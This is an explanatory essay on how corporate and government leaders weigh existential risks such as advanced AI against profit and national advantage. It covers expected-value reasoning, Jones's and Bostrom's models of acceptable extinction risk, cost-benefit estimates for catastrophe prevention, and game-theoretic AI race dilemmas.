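# How Decision-Makers Weigh Existential Risk Against Profit and National Advantage

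## The question, the people who decide, and the kinds of evidence

People who run companies, armies and governments sometimes have to decide whether to take an action that will almost certainly bring a gain but carries a small chance of irreversible disaster. The gain might be profit, economic growth or a lead over a rival country. The disaster would fall on everybody, so the person deciding would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Funding experiments that make a flu virus spread more easily can involve this kind of choice, as can training a more powerful AI model. Philosophers and economists have long studied how people ought to make such choices, but the evidence on how they actually make them is patchy.

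### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A nuclear war that killed everyone would count, and so would one that left a few survivors with no way to rebuild. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveyed the possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* because "it is not completely clear what this notion amounts to". This ambiguity matters when people give probabilities. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) points out that some who give a probability of AI "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

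Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from unlikely but extremely bad outcomes. For someone who owns a house by a river, a flood that carries the house away is in the tail, while a damp cellar every few winters is not.

A decision-maker, or elite, is a person whose position gives them large influence over a decision. A minister who can cancel a weapons programme is one, but the analyst who drafts the briefing usually isn't. *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations* (Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund, 2021) gives examples including legislators, ambassadors, senior judges and military representatives. For new technologies, the list must also include company heads and investors. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021), one intergovernmental civil servant says that the private sector and the world's financial institutions probably make the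 real decisions.

An external cost is harm that a decision causes to people other than the decision-maker. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives an example. In 2007, badly maintained drains at Pirbright, a British research site, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Nobody could show that a specific party had been negligent, so nobody paid damages. Governments paid for the slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food. Economists expect people to take more risk than is good for society when others bear the loss. A global catastrophe is the extreme case because no laboratory, company or insurer has the money to compensate for it.

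Two further terms come from psychology. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, as when someone turns down a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes the standard demonstration, a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. When subjects chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. Other subjects chose between the same two programmes described by their deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die, and under the second, there was a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die. Of these subjects, 78% chose the second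 programme.

### Doing the sum, and why it wobbles

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of 10,000 ducats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* repeats Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 observation that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for such a ticket but a pauper could not, because losing that much would hurt the pauper more.

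Expected utility fixes this by replacing each outcome's cash value with its worth to the chooser. The same entry gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4, so the walker should leave it. Two leaders could therefore agree on every probability and on which outcome is worst, and still reasonably disagree about a gamble because one thinks the worst outcome is much worse than the other does.

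When a cost-benefit calculation includes a possible catastrophe, the problems start with the probabilities. Suppose a research programme is certain to save 1,000 lives but, according to its safety assessment, has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 8, so the programme saves an expected net 992 lives, and approving it looks easy.

But an assessment can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a figure like one in a billion is only the chance of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

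P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

They suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hidden flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, far larger than the first. At that risk, the invented programme's expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000, giving it a net loss of some 7,000 lives.

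The break-even point is a probability of one in eight million, and nobody can measure whether the true probability is above or below it. The one-in-a-thousand allowance for error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. With an allowance of 1% and everything else unchanged, expected deaths are about 80,000.

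They seem right to argue that doubt about a tiny risk estimate should raise it, because almost any number is higher than one in a billion. This holds even though the true risk could also be lower than the report's figure. For the same reason, doubt about a very high estimate should lower it.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. Counting only people now alive gives 8 billion, and counting everyone who might have lived later could multiply that many times over. If the loss has no upper limit, any probability above zero outweighs any ordinary gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and imprecise probabilities among the four major challenges to expected utility theory. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis cannot handle "fat-tailed" risks, whose extreme outcomes are less rare than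 a bell curve would suggest. Other economists dispute how widely his argument applies.

Even when people agree on the numbers, expected value leaves out some of what matters in comparing risks. Rheinberger and Treich quote three problems devised by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, a 50% chance that 400 die, and the certainty that 200 die. Each has an expected loss of 200 lives. Sunstein thinks a government should give the first problem priority, since losing 200 million people at once would do far more than a million times the damage of losing 200, but he worries that in practice it would come last.

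### Three explanations, and how to tell them apart

Leaders sometimes accept the danger, perhaps because they judge that the benefits outweigh it. Their incentives may also push them into it, because their pay, careers and position against rivals improve when they go ahead and suffer when they hold back. Or they may misjudge rare disasters, for instance by giving small probabilities too much or too little weight. Any of the three can produce the same decision at first, but they lead to different decisions when circumstances change.

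| What changes | If the gamble is judged worth taking | If incentives drive it | If rare disasters are misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders stand to lose more of their own money or career in a disaster | Little change | Less risk-taking | Little change, unless the cost prompts a closer look |
| Rivals credibly commit to slow down | Little change, unless the rivals were part of the case for going ahead | Less risk-taking | Little change |
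| New evidence shows disaster to be likelier | Less risk-taking, in proportion to the evidence | Little change | Too small a change, or too large a one |
| The same facts appear in different words | No change | No change | A change in choice |

Rewording is the clearest of these tests, because a leader who has really weighed a gamble has no reason to change their choice when only the description changes. The effects of changing pay or liability are harder to interpret. Farquhar and colleagues propose that laboratories doing dangerous work should buy compulsory liability insurance or pay a charge equal to the expected harm. If a government required this and the laboratories became more careful, the result would fit the incentive explanation. It would also fit the view that researchers had never grasped the danger, because an insurer would now be estimating it for them and charging them accordingly.

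The explanations can also be true together. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) notes that bad incentives and distorted beliefs can reinforce each other. A lender with little reason to check borrowers has even less reason if everyone at the firm expects house prices never to fall. So it is probably a mistake to look for a single explanation across all cases. It is more useful to ask which change would have altered the decision in a given case.

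### What the evidence can and cannot settle

Experiments are the most direct way to run the rewording test. A researcher gives one version of a scenario to half of a group and a different version to the other half, then compares the answers. Most researchers have done this with students or members of the public, who cost little to recruit and are willing to take part. Asking them to imagine themselves as leaders doesn't make them good substitutes for real ones. Dietrich and colleagues cite work in which citizens told to play the decision-maker gave exaggerated versions of their own views, with hawks becoming more hawkish and doves more dovish.

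Real elites are better subjects but much harder to recruit. They are busy and guarded, presidents and prime ministers are mostly inaccessible, and samples are often too small to test more than one or two ideas at a time. Results from one country's elites, such as Israeli legislators, may not apply elsewhere. Unlike direct questions, though, experiments can draw out answers that officials would be embarrassed to give. In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, and some receive a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with that statement, without revealing anyone's individual answer. Haley Swedlund used this method with senior aid officials in sub-Saharan Africa and estimated that over 45% thought their agency would not suspend aid after severe repression if the recipient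 government complied in other ways.

Simulation exercises resemble experiments, but they let a decision unfold over time. In a 1997 exercise, Alex Mintz and colleagues gave 44 high-ranking US Air Force officers a computer-based decision task in which the set of options changed along the way. The officers tended to compare options by expected utility more in the second stage of the decision than in the first. This fits poorly with any model in which leaders calculate the expected utility of every option from the start. Still, the officers stood to lose nothing by choosing badly, and a simulated crisis cannot reproduce the pressure of a real career or a real rival.

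Low stakes are a worse problem for surveys about life and death. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies in which people chose between policies with the same expected number of deaths, and most of the results leaned towards accepting the riskier option, which might kill many people at once or nobody. This surprising result may not hold for extinction. The choices were hypothetical, few respondents had ever thought like a government planner, and most of the questions put fewer than 1,000 lives at risk, whereas extinction would kill about 8 billion people.

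Interviews get closer to how decisions happen. Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams spoke to 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including officials serving the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Interviewees described short-term incentives, and economic and strategic competition, as obstacles to dealing with catastrophic risk. One partly blamed a lack of time, saying that "law makers are lot like single parents with three jobs". Nathan and Hyams found participants through trusted contacts and referrals, and they do not claim that the results generalise. The interviewees named no new obstacles at the level of the individual, but one would expect roughly that whether or not officials misjudge risk, because people are much better at describing the pressures they work under than their own blind spots. Interviews will therefore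 tend to favour the incentive explanation.

Archives are valuable because they record people facing real stakes and not talking to a researcher. For example, the political scientist Frank Sauer has used recordings of American presidents discussing nuclear weapons to study fear of the bomb. But hindsight can distort how archives are read. After a disaster, ignored memos look like clear warnings, and historians seldom count the equally worried memos about disasters that never came. For extinction the bias is reversed, because every surviving archive comes from a world in which it did not happen.

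A cleverer approach is to look at what people do with their own money. After the 2008 crash, many Americans believed that Wall Street had seen it coming and sold bad mortgages anyway. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that managers who knew house prices would collapse would not buy houses. They took mid-level managers in mortgage securities from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, traced their home purchases in public records, and compared them with stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and lawyers who did not specialise in property. The managers had bought more housing during the boom, often second homes, and did worse on it than the comparison groups. This is evidence that they did not foresee the collapse, but it is not decisive, because the researchers could not see whether managers had hedged by betting against housing elsewhere, and they did not study chief executives.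 The method also does not apply neatly to extinction, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end.

We therefore have to rely heavily on what leaders say, and they have reasons both to overstate the risk and to understate it. Talk of catastrophe can make a product sound powerful, but it can also frighten investors and invite regulation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while voicing more fear in private. One official whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed suggested speaking of "tail end risk mitigation", because talk of global catastrophe scares senior leaders. Numerical estimates of the risk are also poorly supported. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects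 that p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster, sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

These estimates are high, even if they are soft. Most theories of misjudged risk deal with remote dangers such as a large asteroid impact, which experts have put at about one in a billion per year. According to Scribner, Elon Musk has put his p(doom) at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. At that level the correction for flawed arguments hardly matters; Ord and colleagues remark that it might move 10% to 10.001%. Someone who sincerely holds such a belief and goes on building AI is therefore not overlooking a remote possibility. Either they expect enormous benefits, or they think that stopping alone would achieve nothing, or they don't use the figure they give in interviews when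 they decide.

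## The view that the benefits justify the gamble

People often accept small risks of death in exchange for money, and governments use those choices to decide what safety is worth. If each of 10,000 workers wants an extra $1,000 to take on a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, then as a group they accept $10 million for one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use a figure close to it when they assess road and pollution rules. Economists can use the same method, though imperfectly, to estimate how much extinction risk is worth taking.

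### A rule for when to stop

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that running an advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but that each year of running it carries a chance δ of killing everybody. The choice belongs to a social planner, an imaginary ruler who gives everybody's welfare equal weight. The planner picks T, the number of years to run the AI. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then live at the new level of consumption for ever. If consumption today is 1, then

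consumption after use: c = e^(gT)

chance of survival: e^(−δT)

u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, with death counting as zero. The planner maximizes e^(−δT) × u(c). Population size and the weight given to the future multiply the gains and losses equally, so they don't affect the planner's choice.

Running the AI for slightly longer costs δ × u(c), the extra chance of losing everything. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which after rearranging gives

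u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life divided by a person's annual consumption. Jones estimates it for the United States by dividing the value of a statistical life, $10 million, by the 40 years a 40-year-old has left to live, which gives about $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes around $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6.

Now suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The right-hand side is then 10, which is more than the current ratio of 6, so the planner should start using the AI. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. The planner should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches 10. How much richer people must become before then depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as they get richer.

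Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Utility must be 6 + ln c to match the starting value of 6, and the value of a year of life is then 6 + ln c too. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which means people consume about 55 times as much as today. At 10% annual growth, that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%. So this planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a two-in-three chance of making everyone 55 times richer. For comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

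Economists often assume that extra money loses value faster than this as people get richer. They measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 2, utility becomes 7 − 1/c, and the value of a year of life becomes 7c − 1. That value still starts at 6 but reaches 10 when c is only 11/7, or about 1.57. The planner runs the AI for 4.5 years, makes people 57% richer, and accepts a risk of about 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%.

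This technical adjustment cuts the acceptable risk from one in three to 4% because it puts a ceiling on utility. With a coefficient of 2, utility can never rise above 7, and the average American is already at 6, so all the wealth in the universe could improve that person's life by only a sixth. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so enough money can make up for nearly any risk. Leaders who talk about AI making everyone fabulously rich are implicitly taking a position on whether such a ceiling exists, though probably few have thought about it in these terms.

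The answer is just as sensitive to the size of the danger. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never start under any of these utility curves. The tipping point is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", and uncertainty about the true number surely covers both. Whether the logarithmic planner risks human extinction for 40 years or never starts therefore depends on a difference that nobody knows how to measure.

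The simple model also leaves out growth without AI, which makes the gamble look better than it is. American incomes have grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, people would be 57% richer in about 23 years without AI or the 4% chance of extinction, and the 55-fold increase would come in 200 years. In this comparison, AI only makes people rich sooner. An impatient planner might still value that, but it is worth much less than wealth that would otherwise never come.

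### Longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model allows for ordinary growth. The AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction, and the planner asks how high that risk can be before going ahead becomes a mistake. Without AI, incomes grow at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite (a "singularity"). Jones calculates each case twice, once with the death rate unchanged and once with AI-driven medicine halving it, which raises life expectancy to 200.

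| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and a 200-year life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and a 200-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

*Highest one-off extinction risk worth accepting in Jones's second model*

The 93% in the top row is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility. With exactly logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain death is worth taking for infinite consumption, an implication Jones finds unappealing. In the other two rows, infinite consumption is barely better than 10% growth because utility has a ceiling.

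Doubling life expectancy raises the acceptable risk of extinction far more than any amount of money does. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both concern whether people are alive. People who have nothing left to buy can still want to live longer. With a relative risk aversion coefficient of 2, doubling life expectancy raises the acceptable risk from about 5% to 29%.

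This gives a rough check on whether a leader's stated beliefs are consistent. Musk's and Amodei's estimates, which lie between 10% and 25%, are well above the risk Jones's more cautious planners would accept for wealth alone, but below what they would accept for doubled lifespans. A leader with such estimates may be consistent if they sincerely expect AI to defeat ageing, but would need to justify the gamble further if they mention only growth and jobs.

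Without medical gains, caring about future people counts against the gamble. As the planner gives more weight to the distant future, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls towards zero. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner make the related point in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that if the future counts as much as the present, a future in which humans never die out has infinite value, while one in which they do has only finite value.

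Jones gets the opposite result if AI also lengthens lives. A planner who cares a great deal about the future and has a coefficient of 2 or 3 should accept an extinction risk of more than 90% to halve the death rate, because every later generation would benefit too. In a simpler case, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The population also doubles, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

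This result is hard to use as a guide. It assumes the death rate would stay at 1% forever if AI were never built. If ordinary medicine could double lifespans within a few centuries, a patient planner would be risking the whole future to help only the generations who live before that happens, just as with ordinary growth. Jones himself points out that the models omit the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. They also treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people think the chance of extinction is worse.

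### The surgery argument

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases the case for developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, entirely on longer lives. He thinks developing it is more like risky surgery for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the chances add up. Surgery could kill the patient, but if it works, it brings many healthy years. Bostrom argues that humanity is in the patient's position because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

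The basic calculation takes one line. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead, the break-even would be 33%.

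Bostrom doesn't propose launching at a 97% risk, and the later models include several factors that the one-line calculation omits, such as impatience. If people care 3% less about each successive year, then 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. On Bostrom's formulas, the break-even risk then drops to about 44%. The delay tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are consistent with this. With 3% discounting and no prospect of safety improving, it is best to launch at once if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%. The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the thirty-second century as much as next year.

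People may also value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, so one of the models includes a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26 for years of life, which he takes from health economics. Applied to the one-line version, this lowers the break-even only to about 93%. A person with that coefficient would turn down the coin toss but would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which seems to be more risk than most people would take.

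A more important addition is the option of waiting, which Jones left out. Suppose that the risk starts at 50% and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In the first year, waiting lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, while ordinary causes kill about 2.5% of the people who might have benefited. Waiting is clearly worth it. But each further year removes less risk, and after a little more than nine years the two sides balance. Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the level of risk at which people now alive should stop waiting:

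risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk (about 0.105). These values give about 19%. Waiting another 30 years would cut the chance of extinction to less than 1%, but more than half the people now alive, the only people included in the model, would die in the meantime.

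In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is short. A long wait is unnecessary when safety improves very fast, because the danger is soon gone, and it achieves little when safety hardly improves at all. Delays of many decades make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow but still useful.

Safety research probably won't proceed at a constant speed, so Bostrom also considers a version with stages. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at everything) exists, researchers must work with weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can examine it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects safety research to then advance rapidly for weeks or months and fairly fast for perhaps another year, before returns diminish. A pause is therefore most valuable just after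 the system exists and before anyone deploys it widely. In many of these scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and it can make sense to speed up the earlier stage to reach the period of faster safety progress sooner.

Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of the model, developers test the system repeatedly instead of pausing for a fixed time. They launch soon if it keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. This is better than choosing a date in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

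Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor" and "slow to berth" depends on developers being able to pause after moving quickly. If competition prevents the pause, they will have followed only the more dangerous half of the advice. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he also says that leads are currently a matter of months, which might allow for little more than the initial burst of research. A government or international pause could last longer, though Bostrom worries that it might push the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban.

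### Whose operation is it?

Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds, and writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that the focus on living people is a kind of deniability clause, which lets Bostrom present an alarming conclusion and then say that it merely follows from one moral view among several. The complaint is partly fair. Philosophers often, and legitimately, work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold, but policymakers may remember a neat surgical analogy and forget the limits Bostrom put on it. Haggstrom says that the thought of Bostrom's paper in their hands is the stuff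 of nightmares.

Leaving out future people greatly affects the conclusion. Bostrom himself concluded in earlier work that, once they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. The 30-year wait in the example above would greatly harm living people but have almost no effect on the following ten thousand generations. Caring even a little about whether future people exist would be enough to justify waiting past the 19% mark, though how much longer depends on how much one cares.

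Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. In the one-line calculation, then, a 96% chance that everybody dies is exactly as good as the certain death of 96% of humanity, with 1,400-year lives for the rest. Almost anyone would call the second option a massacre, and extinction seems worse, if anything, because it leaves no survivors to carry on. The claim about life expectancy still holds, since it is just arithmetic, but the comparison suggests that life expectancy is a poor measure of whether a policy is acceptable.

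Another objection is that a heart patient consents to surgery, whereas a few companies and governments would be imposing the risks of superintelligence on eight billion people without having asked most of them. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks the support of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. Haggstrom also predicts that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess without a survey behind it, but it is at least as plausible as the opposite guess.

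A defender of Bostrom could reply that nobody consents to dying of old age either, and that delay imposes death on people who would have chosen the operation. This has some force, but we don't normally let a surgeon operate on an unwilling patient because another patient would have said yes. The reply is also stronger for the old and ill than for the young and healthy, and Bostrom agrees that their interests conflict. Under the formula above, people with an average of 20 years left should want to launch once the risk falls to about 32%, while people with 60 years left should wait until it falls to about 13%.

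This matters when a real leader makes the choice instead of a social planner, who gives equal weight to the 20-year-old and the 70-year-old. An ageing executive who wants to live for centuries may judge the odds correctly and still sincerely accept a risk that most of the world would not. Bostrom notes that some people may also want AI sooner for "glory, profit, influence", none of which the models include.

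Profit is the weakest of these motives if Jones is right about the shape of utility. Jones observes that rich people should be less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher consumption. With a coefficient of 2, a person who consumes ten times the American average already has a utility of 6.9 out of a possible 7, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a 1.4% risk of death. A wealthy founder who accepts a 20% risk therefore cannot sensibly be doing it for what the money buys. Longer life, fame, or a real concern for the poor might explain the choice. So might a belief that rivals will build the technology anyway, in which case the risk hardly depends on what the founder does.

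### Buying the risk down

People who accept the gamble can still spend money to improve the odds. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up around 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

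Spending can't eliminate the whole risk, though, so Jones makes assumptions about what it can achieve. In the main case, the risk of extinction is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or about 1.6 years of GDP in total. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.67%.

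That is a very high price for a third of a percentage point, but it is worth paying in the model because the third of a point applies to everybody. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting one, the same size as the present generation, raises the figure to 29.5%.

Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the usefulness of spending and the value of life. The average best share was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, which for America would be more than $310 billion a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending would have achieved too little. The second possibility is the argument's main weakness, since there is no good evidence on how much safety a billion dollars buys, and it isn't obvious that the field could use hundreds of billions a year sensibly. But it would be surprising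 if the right amount were anywhere near the present one. In an interview with Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Thornley use the standard cost-benefit methods of US government agencies to reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since such an event would kill at least five in every nine people, each American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a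 car accident.

They then price a package of precautions, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in a few steps:

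1. A fall of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it at a steep 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

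The package passes the cost-benefit test even though the calculation ignores everyone outside the United States. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefits alone is worth about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

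The argument depends on that estimate, which they don't defend in detail. They ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. The estimate seems reasonable for the biological measures, which make up most of the cost and would also help against ordinary pandemics. It is harder to judge for AI, where they allow up to $10 billion for research and governance and nobody knows what would work. But the package would break even if it reduced the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points, so the estimate doesn't have to be very accurate.

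Shulman and Thornley's argument also avoids appeals to the far future, which could justify almost any hardship now. They think no democracy would accept such hardship. Voters can want protection for themselves and their children without caring about people in the year 3000.

This makes it harder to believe that governments accept catastrophic risks because they have weighed them against the benefits. In Jones's model, putting a monetary value on lives can justify running a dangerous AI for the sake of growth, but it also justifies spending heavily to make the AI safer. A government that had done this calculation would be doing both. Yet Shulman and Thornley find that the United States seriously underspends on preventing catastrophes, by the standards its own agencies already apply to traffic and pollution.

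## The view that rivalry and misplaced rewards drive the risk-taking

A person can understand a danger and still accept it, because holding back may hurt them more than it protects them. A company that spends six months on safety tests may lose its customers to a competitor that skips the tests. A minister who prevents a disaster gets little thanks, since nobody sees what was avoided. If catastrophic risks usually arise this way, explaining the danger to leaders will achieve little, and it makes more sense to change what they gain by taking the risk.

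### A race between two players

Suppose two countries are developing the same powerful technology, and each can either race or work carefully. Each values winning at 100, sharing the technology at 60, losing at 20, and a catastrophe, which would hit both, at 0. If neither races, they share the technology. If only one races, it wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 60 on average, the same as sharing.

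Racing also makes a catastrophe likelier. The risk is 5% if both hold back, 15% if one races and 30% if both do. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.95 × 60 = 57 | 0.85 × 20 = 17 |
| Race | 0.85 × 100 = 85 | 0.70 × 60 = 42 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 85 instead of 57 if the rival holds back, and 42 instead of 17 if the rival races. The rival faces the same choice, so both race. Each ends up with 42 when both could have had 57, and the chance of catastrophe is six times what it needed to be. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries have calculated correctly and already have good information about the danger, so better information wouldn't help.

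Now suppose that racing is much more dangerous, with a 50% risk if one country races and 60% if both do.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.95 × 60 = 57 | 0.50 × 20 = 10 |
| Race | 0.50 × 100 = 50 | 0.40 × 60 = 24 |

Each country now does better by matching its rival. Holding back scores 57 rather than 50 if the rival holds back, while racing still scores 24 rather than 10 if the rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, stable outcomes in which neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each country prefers mutual restraint, but on these numbers it should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

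With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma when the risk from a lone racer passes 43%. Each side acts on the risk it perceives, and the two sides may perceive it differently. A government that believes the lower set of figures will race whatever its rival does. A second government that believes the higher figures should then race too, because its payoff is 24 if it races and 10 if it doesn't, even though it thinks there is a 60% chance of catastrophe. One government that believes the lower figures is therefore enough to start a race, and to outsiders both governments look equally reckless.

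The result also depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than losing. A score of 0 puts catastrophe only 20 points below defeat. If it scores −300 instead, holding back is better whatever the rival does, even with the original risks of 5%, 15% and 30%. Few people would say that losing a technological contest is nearly as bad as extinction, but leaders under pressure may act as if it were. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The three compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

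### How many rivals, and what they know

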